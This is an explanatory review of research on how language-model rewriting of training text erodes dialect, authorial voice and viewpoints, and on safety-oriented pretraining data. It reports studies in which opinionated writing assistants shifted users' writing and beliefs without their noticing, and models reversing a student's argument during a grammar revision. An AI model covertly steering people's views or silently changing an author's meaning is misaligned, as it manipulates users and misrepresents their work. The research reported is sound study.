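Correcting mistakes can't explain most of the loss. A conventional grammar-correction tool lowered LUAR's accuracy on the blogs by 15 points, compared with 66.5 for full rewriting. Qwen2.5's small size wasn't the main cause either, since GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash lowered accuracy by about 60 points. Most of the loss remained even with an instruction to preserve the author's voice.

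Some trace of the author survives rewriting. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified the author every time from eight original messages and about half the time from eight rewritten ones. Random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. LUAR had been given only unrewritten text by these authors so, as with the scientific abstracts, a system that had learned from rewritten examples might do better.

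Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found smaller losses when classifiers guessed broader traits, such as an author's gender or personality, with F1 scores falling by about 0.06 on average. The result was worst for age, where F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from random guesses.

Some authors might be glad to be harder to identify, such as someone who wrote under a pseudonym about an illness or a bad boss. For a training corpus, it matters more whether the range of individual styles survives.

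### Moving together or growing alike

Rewriting can shift the range of writers' styles or narrow it, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose three writers use 10, 20 and 30 contractions per thousand words. If a rewriter removes five from each, leaving 5, 15 and 25, the result is a shared shift, because the differences between the writers stay the same. If it changes the counts to 18, 20 and 22, the result is homogenization, because the writers become more alike even though the average hasn't moved. Halving everyone's contractions does both, since it lowers the average and halves the differences.

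van Nuenen's stories show a large shift and more modest homogenization. Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 78 percent of 58 features of style, and GPT-5.4's on 60 percent. But the average distance of Claude's texts from the center of their group, across all the features, fell by only 9 percent.

In another of his tests, a program looked for the original most similar in style to each rewrite. It found the right one for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 percent by chance. These low rates could mean that the stories had become alike, but a shared shift could also produce them. In the example above, the writer who started with 20 contractions ends up with 15, which is as close to the first writer's original 10 as to their own 20. A slightly larger shift would match them to the wrong person, even though all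 three writers remained as different from one another as before.

Sourati and colleagues tested for homogenization directly. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, and measured how much writing complexity varied between texts. When the models were prompted to rephrase or to correct grammar, the variance fell by 16 to 51 percent in 11 of 12 cases. It rose by 23 percent in the other, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. Because variance is based on squared distances, even the 51 percent drop means the typical distance from the average shrank by only about 30 percent. The measure also covers only complexity, so it could stay the same even if the texts lost all their dialect.

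They also looked at stories, local news and abstracts published online. Variation in complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, but in the abstracts the decline had begun earlier. Utami and Sasano found something similar in unrewritten papers, where their classifiers' accuracy fell most between papers up to 2015 and those from 2016 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. Recent web text may therefore restore less variety than older text when developers use it as mix-in data, and language models are probably only part of the reason.

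What a developer can do about a change in a corpus depends on whether the corpus has shifted or become more uniform. Using several rewriters might help with uniformity, because their habits differ, but it would do less about a shift they share. Van Nuenen tested three models from different companies, and all three moved each of the 13 features in the same direction.

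## Does rewriting change viewpoints and values?

A text can lose its dialect and its author's voice and still make the same argument. The tenant's post, rewritten in mainstream English, still tells neighbors to withhold rent. Most of the evidence on whether arguments survive rewriting comes from student essays and writing assistants, where changes to the argument are usually accidental or part of an experiment. But developers have also rewritten web text to change the values it conveys, and one project produced over 100 billion tokens this way.

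### Accidental changes of position

In the first of three studies in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five of them, chosen at random, had access to a chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, and the other 45, the control group, wrote without one. A second model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9 percent more common among people who had the chatbot write much of their essay than in the control group.

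This is a relative increase, and it rests on only about 27 heavy users, so a few essays either way would change it a lot. The comparison also isn't randomized. Of the 55 people with access, 28 had the chatbot write little or none of their text, and 12 of those refused to use it for writing. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more likely to have the chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one alone. Comparing all 55 with the 45 without access would avoid this, but Abdulhai and colleagues report stance separately for light and heavy users.

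Relying on GPT-4o to judge stance adds some doubt, because it could mistake a cautiously worded "yes" for a neutral essay. Many people would also sincerely answer the essay question with "it depends." One light user seemed undecided before the chatbot's suggestion. The draft pointed out that a walk outside costs nothing, then asked whether anyone can enjoy one while worrying about bills. The chatbot offered a tidier way to express that uncertainty by suggesting the writer ask whether financial stability is essential to happiness, and the finished essay concluded that the answer may depend on the individual.

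The second study is closer to corpus rewriting because it starts from finished texts. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, got feedback from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare the models' revisions with the students' own. The students typically changed how often they used each part of speech by less than 5 percent. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent.

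Rewriting also changed some of the arguments. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to revise for grammar, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits," dropped the "perhaps," and said America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently." The revision keeps a weaker form of the student's conclusion, but its reason now supports the opposite side.

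Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of changed conclusions but don't count them, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Their "minimal" condition used the prompt "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," so the large changes it produced don't show that models ignore a request for minimal edits. The changes are still informative about corpora, since many corpus prompts contain much the same instruction.

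The grammar prompt changed the essays far less. On one embedding measure, Gemini and GPT moved them by about 0.04 to 0.05 when revising for grammar, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 when rewriting. In the main experiments, the models also received the expert's feedback, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. On a second embedding measure, grammar revisions by the same two models moved the essays about three times as far with the feedback as without it. Some of the changes in meaning may therefore come from models following advice about content, which a model rewriting a corpus wouldn't receive.

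The two studies had different results. Heavy chatbot use was associated with neutral essays, but Abdulhai and colleagues say the revised student essays tended to favor self-driving cars. One student had discussed both sides at length before concluding in favor of the cars, while GPT's version began with the claim that the benefits outweigh the risks. The revision was less balanced than the original, so rewriting doesn't always make an argument blander.

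The third study concerns peer reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that a detector classed as machine-written. The machine-written reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 on a ten-point scale, a difference of 0.3 points rather than the full point reported in the abstract. They also praised reproducibility more than twice as often and clarity about a third less often. The machine-written reviews apparently used different criteria, but reviewers who use a model may differ from those who don't, and the study did not test rewriting.

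### The same essays, the opposite conclusion

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve arguments from several collections, including the same student essays on self-driving cars. They concluded that "semantically the texts do not change." (This is a different Niklaus from the one behind FinePhrase.)

Huber and Niklaus's measures can't really establish whether rewriting changes an essay's viewpoint. They scored sentiment, coherence and discourse structure, but not which side an essay takes. Swapping "perks" and "cons," as Claude did, might hardly affect any of these scores. They also read ten texts from each collection alongside the rewrites by their strongest model, a variant of Llama 3.1, and found that it kept the existing structure and most of the content, including a student's doubtful claim that GPS could send a car down a flight of stairs. This is decent evidence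 that the model wasn't replacing whole arguments, though the sample was small.

One of their results suggests that rewriting may remove some of an author's claims. A classifier counted "major claims," the sentences that state an author's overall position, and found on average about half a claim fewer per student essay after rewriting. But it found more of them after rewriting in a different collection of essays. The model also merged many sentences, so a claim could have become part of a longer sentence without disappearing.

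The two papers also seem to disagree about emotion, but their findings are compatible. Huber and Niklaus found that average sentiment moved slightly toward neutral, from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models used more emotional words, both positive and negative. A rewrite that adds praise and criticism in similar amounts keeps roughly the same overall sentiment.

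To settle the main disagreement, researchers could show people the original and rewritten essays in random order, without saying which is which, and ask what position each author takes.

### Assistants with opinions

Writing assistants can also influence a text while its author is still writing it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) found in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* that an assistant's suggestions moved Indian writers toward Western styles. As the title indicates, they saw this as a loss of cultural content as well as style. A description of a festival can stay accurate while its values change, if the writer starts explaining the day to outsiders instead of sharing it with people who celebrate it.

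Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write alone, with an assistant built to argue that it was good, or with one built to argue that it was bad. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue its side in a given sentence, though they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

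Participants' opinions shifted too, though less. In a later survey, 45 percent of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent found its suggestions unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues needed two instructions to produce this slant. They first put a hidden instruction before each person's text, but when someone argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions followed that person's opinion. So they inserted a second instruction just before the latest sentence. This is mildly reassuring about accidental slant, since the suggestions otherwise tended to match the writer's opinion. But GPT-3 is a very old model by now, and it was continuing people's text rather than revising it.

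A larger follow-up study covered more divisive topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, which they reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). Their final paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in March 2026. Participants' writing and the beliefs they later reported both moved toward the assistant's position, and most didn't realize it. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift, and the suggestions influenced people more than reading ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

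Warnings may work better when the persuasion is overt. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans debated economic policy with ChatGPT. It was less persuasive when the researchers had first told people that its training data favored the other party.

Corpus rewriting doesn't have the same effect on people's beliefs, because the author never sees the new version. But the effect on their writing matters for corpora, because mix-in data can include posts that people wrote with an assistant.

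### Rewriting text to make it safer

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used rewriting to change values on purpose. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after pretraining, and later training can easily undo this. Maini and colleagues wanted a model to learn safer behavior from the pretraining corpus. They worried that deleting every harmful page would also delete knowledge of subjects such as the Holocaust, so they had a model rewrite many of those pages to explain what was wrong or dangerous.

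They began by writing a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). GPT-4o-mini applied it to a sample of web pages, and the researchers used the results to choose and train cheaper graders for the full corpus. Each page got the higher of two graders' scores, because they preferred flagging harmless pages to missing harmful ones. The score determined what happened to the page:

| Score | Examples of what earns it | What Maini and colleagues did |
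|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept the page |
| 1 | Slang, mild profanity, mentions of alcohol | Rewrote it |
| 2 | Brief mentions of political or religious beliefs; mild medical or legal advice without a disclaimer | Rewrote it |
| 3 | Brief mentions of crime or self-harm; moderate violence; insults to social groups | Rewrote it |
| 4 | Strong profanity; detailed references to illegal activities | Turned it into refusals and moral lessons |
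| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, graphic sexual content involving illegal acts | Turned it into refusals and moral lessons |

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each page scored 1 to 3 using a randomly chosen prompt. The formats included a textbook chapter, a podcast script, a TED talk, and a conversation between a parent and child. The published prompts all address or portray middle school students. Their instructions are to keep the core ideas, explain why anything sensitive is sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. Several also require a positive ending.

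One of their examples is a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original describes the bodies of the Black victims and says that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about a picture of "some people hanging from trees," and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history, often connected to racism. The printed part of the conversation explicitly condemns the killings, which the original didn't. But it leaves out the city, the year and the postcards' popularity as souvenirs. That last detail is arguably the most damning, because it shows how openly people celebrated the murders.

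### How much safer did it make the model?

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data, then gave them all standard safety training. At that point the models looked almost equally safe. The differences appeared after further training on ordinary math problems, which can weaken a model's refusals. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer:

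| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewrites | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Deleting every flagged page made the model less safe, and adding the rewrites made it safer than the model trained on the original text. This supports rewriting over deletion, at least for safety. But the rewrites lowered the rate by only about 5 points compared with the original text, and the refusals and moral lessons lowered it by another 14. The rate fell to about 8 percent when the researchers also marked harmful passages with a tag and steered the model's answers away from text likely to produce that tag.

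Because the researchers added each step to the previous ones, we can't tell how well the refusals and moral lessons would have worked with the original pages left in. If the original pages plus refusals did nearly as well, a developer could get most of the safety without rewriting anyone's mild profanity or religious remarks.

A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), examines whether timing matters. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with only pages rated safe. They introduced the rewrites and other safety data at the beginning, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. When the models generated text in the usual way, introducing this data after 20 or 60 percent of training generally gave the safest results. When the researchers steered answers away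 from the harmfulness tag, introducing it at the beginning worked best.

Models that started later also saw less safety data, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity alone doesn't explain the results.

The model with the early start also did better on trivia, answering 12.7 percent of questions correctly, compared with 6.0 percent for the model that saw only safe pages. The added text, which included the rewrites, therefore seems to have taught it facts that the safe pages lacked. Starting later reduces the amount of rewritten text but doesn't bring back the flagged originals, because the first phase leaves those out too.

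### Who decided what counts as harmful?

The researchers wrote the scale, and a commercial model applied it to the examples that set the standard for the other graders. Maini and colleagues checked some scores by hand and rejected several graders for being too sensitive, including one that had flagged a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartners as "illegal activity." They don't describe consulting the people whose pages they rewrote, or groups who might disagree about what is offensive.

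The lower end of the scale covers a lot of everyday writing. The tenant's post could score 1 if a grader took "Landlord be raising the rent" for slang. It could score 2 because "Keep your money till he fix it" is legal advice without a disclaimer. Score 5 includes "calls to action against individuals or groups," which a very literal grader might apply to a rent strike. The remark that repairmen are "looting us," in the post about the broken pump, could count as an insult to a social group, which scores 3.

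The scale has no exception for people describing what happened to them. Suppose someone writes in a support forum, "He broke my wrist in March and I told the nurse I fell. If yours has started checking your phone, pack a bag tonight." This would probably score 3 for violence. One prompt turns such texts into a conversation between two middle schoolers that ends with a suggestion to learn more or talk to a trusted adult. The rewriter might keep the point that controlling behavior can come before violence, since it is supposed to keep the core ideas. But it would remove the woman's firsthand account and her advice to leave at once.

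A longer or angrier account, with more detail about drug use or with strong profanity, could get a worse score of 4. The researchers prompted a model to turn such pages into dialogues in which a user makes a request containing the problematic parts of the text and an assistant declines. Someone describing an addiction or a sexual assault could thus become someone making an improper request. The researchers then turned these dialogues into lessons about why the request was wrong. A model could learn from enough of these examples that the subject itself is shameful, though neither paper tested for this.

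It is unclear how often this happened, but personal accounts were probably rare because the pages for rewriting came from FineWeb-Edu, which favors educational material. There are also good reasons not to train on such accounts word for word. The writer may have been addressing a few people in a similar situation, and a model could hurt someone by repeating an explicit description of self-harm. These reasons justify leaving some accounts out or removing identifying details, but not changing who is speaking.

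### Is balance neutral?

Safety rewriting adds a moral judgment to a text, while a Wikipedia-style rewrite is more likely to remove one. People can reasonably disagree about whether removing it is fair.

The case for removing opinions is that millions of people with different politics may use a model trained on the corpus, and few of them would want it to take a stranger's side in a rent dispute. In the experiments on writing assistants, people absorbed an assistant's slant without noticing it, which supports this concern. Keeping every opinion isn't neutral either, because some people post far more than others, and a pipeline that rewrites a page five times would repeat its opinion five times. Removing all opinions at least doesn't require a developer to choose among them.

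The opposing view is that impersonal balance is also a norm, and that it suits some people better than others. A property company's website might say, "Rent is due on the first of the month. Late payments incur a fee." This expresses the landlord's interests, but it reads as plain information, so a rewriter would have little reason to change it. A tenant's advice to "Keep your money till he fix it" is obviously an opinion, so it becomes "Some tenants withhold rent, a practice that landlords oppose," which reports what tenants do and no longer advises it.

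*Playing with the dials of belief* describes a similar hypothetical for chatbots. If developers made an assistant more soothing, it might play down anger about policing when it came from communities whose anger earlier training had flagged as abusive, while leaving anger about taxes mostly alone. The developers would have asked only for more optimism, but the assistant would treat some people's grievances as feelings to manage rather than as information.

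Critics of balance can also argue that not every document in a corpus needs to be impartial. A newspaper's letters page can be fair even though each letter is one-sided, and a model that reads only balanced summaries may never learn how a committed person argues. But a collection of one-sided documents is fair only if it represents people's views reasonably well, and web text often doesn't.

Part of the disagreement is about facts, and researchers could test it by rewriting texts from both sides of a dispute between tenants and landlords and having people rate each author's position before and after. Suppose the scale runs from −10, fully on the tenants' side, to +10, fully on the landlords'. If the tenants' texts average −8 before rewriting and −2 after, while the landlords' go from +4 to +3, both sets of texts become milder. But with equal numbers of each, the overall average moves from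 −2 to +0.5, so the corpus leans toward landlords. If both sides instead kept the same share of their original strength, the claim that balance treats people alike would be much easier to defend.

The raters should include tenants and landlords, and the researchers should report each group's answers separately. If both groups considered the rewrites fair, that would count in favor of removing opinions. If only the landlords did, that would suggest the rewriter had treated the landlords' view as neutral.

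Abdulhai and colleagues found that models revising essays on self-driving cars moved them in a common direction, which they describe as support for the cars. This is limited evidence that rewriting doesn't simply remove opinions, since that should have moved essays for and against the cars toward the middle from opposite sides. But the essays covered only one topic, and the measure compares embeddings, which also respond to changes in vocabulary.

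A good test would also separate opinions from the way people express them, by including calm and angry texts from both tenants and landlords. If a rewriter preserved the calm arguments from both sides and weakened the angry ones, it would be penalizing anger rather than the tenants' position. This could still affect tenants more if they have more to be angry about, but developers could fix much of that by instructing the rewriter to leave strong feelings in.

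## Do models trained on rewritten text inherit its norms?

Rewriting training text could make people's language more uniform, but only if the rewritten text is less varied than its sources, models trained on it write with less variety too, and people who use those models start writing more alike. There is good evidence that the text loses variety. There is plenty of evidence about how models trained on it perform on tests, but very little about how they write. The evidence about people concerns language models in general, not models trained on rewritten text.

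### Is the rewritten text less varied?

The rewriting experiments found that rewriting small collections of text removed dialect markers and weakened personal styles. Two teams have also measured variety in text rewritten for pretraining, though only by counting words. Nguyen and colleagues counted unique pairs of adjacent words in samples of equal length. High-scoring web pages had the most, closely followed by ReWire's rewrites. Wikipedia-style paraphrases and two other kinds of synthetic text had slightly fewer. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text contained a slightly narrower range of individual words than Common Crawl.

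Both differences are small, and neither count distinguishes dialect from clutter. Some of the words that Kang and colleagues found missing from training sets were Danish or Turkish, and an English corpus can lose those without much harm. But a rewriter could remove every habitual "be" from a corpus without changing the number of unique words, because mainstream English uses "be" too.

The gap looks larger when models write without a source document. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares human and model answers used for fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining. The human answers scored 89.2 for diversity and the model answers 79.6. A model rewriting a source document probably stays closer to human wording.

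### The FinePhrase experiments

The most thorough tests of how rewritten text affects a model were done for FinePhrase. Niklaus and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their training data. Most had 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on 21 billion tokens. By default, half of the tokens came from web pages that FineWeb-Edu's filter had scored 4 or 5, and half from rewrites of such pages by Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They then varied the prompt, the rewriter, the source documents and the data mixed with the rewrites.

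They tested each model on twelve benchmarks in six groups:

- general knowledge: ARC and MMLU Redux
- reading comprehension: SQuAD v2 and DROP
- reasoning: OpenBookQA and XCSQA
- everyday language understanding: WinoGrande, PIQA and HellaSwag
- math: GSM8K
- tables: WikiTableQuestions and TriviaQA

The scores are useful for comparing recipes but aren't percentages of correct answers. Guessing would get about a quarter of HellaSwag's four-option questions right, yet unrewritten DCLM text, which did best on it, scored only 9.25. These are the averages over all twelve benchmarks:

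| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Web pages only** | |
| DCLM | 13.77 |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 13.00 |
| FineWeb pages scored 4 or 5 | 11.82 |
| FineWeb pages scored 0 or 1 | 8.83 |
| **Half FineWeb pages scored 4 or 5, half rewrites as:** | |
| Math problems | 15.31 |
| Tables | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers (NVIDIA) | 14.58 |
| FAQs | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Continuations in the same style (BeyondWeb) | 13.73 |
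| Expert responses (ReWire) | 13.72 |
| Condensed versions (NVIDIA's Distill) | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases (NVIDIA) | 13.14 |
| Lists of facts (NVIDIA) | 13.11 |
| Summaries (BeyondWeb) | 13.01 |
| Textbook-style passages (NVIDIA's Extract Knowledge) | 11.81 |

The Wikipedia-style mixture scored below unrewritten DCLM text, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the mixture contained no DCLM text. Adding the paraphrases to the FineWeb pages raised the score by 1.32 points over the pages alone, while adding tutorials raised it by 2.48 and math problems by 3.49. Extract Knowledge, which also specifies English like Wikipedia's, didn't raise it.

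An encyclopedic register therefore doesn't account for most of the gain. BeyondWeb's Continue prompt, the only one that asks for the author's own style, scored 0.59 points higher than the Wikipedia prompt. Some of that difference could be chance, since repeated runs of two other recipes had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.49 points. Still, developers don't seem to gain much by requiring encyclopedic prose.

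The formats that help models most keep even less of the author's voice. One of the published FinePhrase samples starts from a page about Paul Revere Williams, a Black architect who designed homes for celebrities in Los Angeles. The FAQ and tutorial versions both mention racism, but the table only lists seven of his clients, including Frank Sinatra and Lucille Ball. A table has no narrator and hardly any grammar, so little of a dialect can survive in it.

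Part of the gain may come from practice with the test format. More than half of the math format's lead over DCLM comes from one benchmark, SQuAD v2, where models answer questions about a passage. Niklaus and colleagues themselves warn against confusing good training data with data that matches the benchmarks.

### What the rejected pages teach

All four structured formats did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, the tests of everyday situations and physical tasks. For example, the table format scored 7.38 on HellaSwag, compared with DCLM's 9.25.

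Low-scoring web pages can make up for some of what rewriting loses. They beat high-scoring pages on HellaSwag by 8.95 to 7.51. When Niklaus and colleagues mixed tutorials with low-scoring pages instead of high-scoring ones, the HellaSwag score rose from 7.71 to 8.75, but the overall average fell from 14.30 to 13.61. Models apparently learn something about ordinary life from pages an educational filter would reject that they don't learn from better-rated pages or their rewrites.

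Models trained on rewrites alone scored lower than models trained on rewrites mixed with web pages, for all four formats. Without the web pages, the average score fell from 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials, from 14.83 to 13.74 for tables and from 14.45 to 13.12 for FAQs, but only from 15.31 to 15.20 for math problems. Niklaus and colleagues say that mixing helps mainly by restoring everyday understanding, but their detailed scores suggest a broader benefit. Adding web pages to the tutorials raised HellaSwag from 6.39 to 7.71 and raised SQuAD v2 much more, from 33.88 to 45.49.

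Kang and colleagues trained about 400 models and settled on a mix with about 30 percent rephrased text. For Wikipedia-like rephrasing, that share was best at every scale they tested. For question-and-answer rephrasing, the best share fell from about 50 percent for the smallest models and datasets toward 30 percent for the largest.

Kang and colleagues judged the models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of English. This is closer to a test of inheritance than a science quiz is. They project that as models grow, those trained only on rephrased text would fall behind those trained only on Common Crawl. That suggests rephrased text lacks something that ordinary web text has, though the loss figures don't show whether the missing element involves dialect or voice.

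### When a tidier rewriter makes worse data

Developers may have their own reasons to want variety. Niklaus and colleagues compared six families of rewriters on the four structured formats. Models trained on data from SmolLM2 did best, with an average score of 16.55, while those trained on data from Qwen 3, a rewriter of the same size, did worst, with 14.49.

Qwen 3 was nevertheless more reliable than SmolLM2. When asked for math problems, it got 78.9 percent of its equations right, compared with 57.3 percent for SmolLM2. It almost always included some math, while 23 percent of SmolLM2's outputs contained no digits. When asked for a math problem about Paul Revere Williams, for example, SmolLM2 wrote a question about who he was.

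But Qwen 3 was far more repetitive. Its 10,000 outputs had only 40 different openings, judged by their first ten characters. Niklaus and colleagues call this template collapse, in which a rewriter follows one pattern so consistently that a model trained on its output learns less from each new example.

The explanation is plausible, but the variety of openings alone doesn't predict which rewriter is best. Gemma 3 had 1,857 openings, almost as many as SmolLM2, but its data averaged only 14.72, while Falcon 3 had 476 and came second with 15.54. Across rewriters, rigid formatting correlated only weakly with performance (−0.29). SmolLM2's earlier training on rewriting exercises may explain as much of its success as its variety does. Template collapse also mainly concerns layout, so a rewriter could begin every problem differently and still write them all in mainstream English.

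A rewriter's general ability doesn't predict how useful its output is as training data. *BeyondWeb* (2025) compares four rewriters whose benchmark scores ranged from 59.6 to 66.6 percent. The models trained on their output scored within a point of one another, and the weakest rewriter produced the best data. Kang and colleagues found that a rewriter with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion, and did worse at Wikipedia-like rephrasing. A developer could probably choose a rewriter for how well it preserves dialect without losing much on benchmarks, though neither team tested this.

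### Does a model learn what its register teaches?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of register, because a tutorial also differs from a web page in content and layout. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, came closer by training models on human-written web text from one register at a time. They trained each 1.7-billion-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens and tested it on nine standard benchmarks.

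The models' strengths tended to match their training text. The model trained on how-to instructions was among the best at physical reasoning and at completing everyday scenes, but among the worst on academic knowledge. The model trained on narratives did well on questions about social situations. The news model did surprisingly badly overall, while the model trained on opinionated writing, such as reviews and sermons, ranked fourth across the twelve categories of text.

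Adding opinionated writing to a mixture of instructions and descriptions clearly raised the average benchmark score, and the new mixture beat a model trained on FineWeb. This suggests that a rewriter that removes opinions could remove something that helps even on ordinary benchmarks. But adding discussion forums and transcribed speech lowered the average, so a developer who relied on these benchmarks might leave out the forum with the post about the broken pump. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks disadvantage some registers. None of them measures poetic ability, for instance, so a model trained on song lyrics had little chance to do well.

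A study of Québec French complicates the idea that models learn a region's language best from informal text. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) further trained nine existing models on 30 million tokens of Québec text. One version of the text was formal (literature, Wikipedia and news), and another was informal (forums, social media and transcribed speech). They then asked the models to choose the meaning of each of 4,633 Québec expressions from ten options.

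Models learned the expressions better from formal text than from informal text, by an average of 5.3 points. Informal text lowered the scores of eight of the nine models, though it improved their handling of standard French expressions.

Formality itself doesn't seem to explain the gains. For CroissantLLM, the model that gained most, removing literature from the full mixture cut the score from 33.7 to 28.3, while removing Wikipedia, which supplied twice as much text, left it almost unchanged at 33.8. Khan and colleagues suspect that old Québec books contain more of the traditional expressions in the test.

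The formal text that helped came from Québec authors who used the expressions themselves, so this result doesn't support rewriting forum posts as formal prose. A rewriter that produced Wikipedia-style French would be more likely to remove the expressions. The study also tested only whether models understood the expressions, not whether they used them. Grammar scores hardly changed, but the grammar test covers errors listed in official Québec guidelines, so it measures knowledge of a standard more than of everyday speech.

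Another of its results suggests that loss can be a misleading measure. When trained on the text without literature, CroissantLLM got its best prediction scores on unseen Québec text but nearly its worst score on the expressions. Khan and colleagues attribute the better predictions to easier text, not better learning. Kang and colleagues avoid that problem by testing all their models on the same text, but an average over many kinds of English could still hide the disappearance of a small regional vocabulary.

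### What standard-English tests miss

The benchmarks used for the single-register models, like FinePhrase's, are all in standard English, so a model could lose much of its ability to understand AAL without its scores falling.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that current models already do worse on reasoning problems in AAL than on the same problems in mainstream English. Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-5.5 models all showed this gap. The study didn't compare models by how much rewritten text they had trained on, so it can't show whether rewriting contributes to the gap.

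Yang also examined gradients, the adjustments that training on a text would make to a model's parameters. A problem and its AAL version have the same meaning, but their gradients were less alike than those from two unrelated documents in mainstream English. A model would therefore probably learn different things from the tenant's post and its standardized version.

Spelling and vocabulary provide a rough precedent. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted how often the forms in 1,813 American-British pairs appeared in six pretraining corpora, none of them rewritten. American forms were more common in all six, making up 73 to 87 percent of the spellings. Models also wrote mostly American English by default, and asking for British English didn't always change that. This is consistent with models inheriting the norms of their corpora, but it is only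 a correlation. American forms also made up 76 percent of the matches in datasets developers use for later tuning, so pretraining may not be the main cause.

The most direct evidence of inheritance concerns values. Maini and colleagues trained models on safe pages and explanatory rewrites, which made them somewhat safer than training on the original text did, but those rewrites changed values on purpose. A slight, unintended bias toward politeness or neutrality might have a weaker effect, and researchers would have to look for it in the model's writing.

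### Model collapse, then and now

In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for the decline that can follow when models train repeatedly on model-generated text. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued in 2024 that as little as 1 percent synthetic text could cause it. Kang and colleagues point out that this early work relied on simplified theory and small experiments, such as training a 124-million-parameter model on a collection of simple stories.

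The predictions of collapse haven't held up well for rewriting as developers now practice it. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse after one round of training on rephrased text. Training on textbook chapters that a model wrote from keywords did raise the loss, much as the theory predicted. Niklaus and colleagues tried mixtures with 10 to 90 percent rewritten text, and all beat DCLM. Developers have since used such mixtures to train full-scale models.

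Rewriting is probably safer because each round can start again from human documents. Suppose habitual "be" appears ten times per million words in the source text, and a rewriter removes half of them. If a developer mixes equal amounts of original and rewritten text, the corpus has 7.5 per million. A later developer who repeats this with the same pages and rewriter also gets 7.5.

The loss could still grow if later rewriters, trained on less AAL, removed more of it, or if the source pages changed. For example, if new web text contained only eight instances per million, the same process would leave six. Kang and colleagues tested a single round, so their results don't show whether either happens. Guo and colleagues (2024) had already found that the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings fell when models trained repeatedly on synthetic text.

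### The loop through people

Source pages might change in this way if people adopt the habits of the models they use. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that a loop has already started in which models favor common patterns, people absorb those patterns, and later models learn from their writing.

Much of the evidence in their review concerns text that people wrote with a model's help or that a model wrote alone. For example, college application essays written by models varied less than students' essays and sounded more like those of affluent applicants. Such text can end up in a corpus, but it doesn't mean that anyone's own habits have changed, because a person who submits a polished essay may write the next day exactly as they did before.

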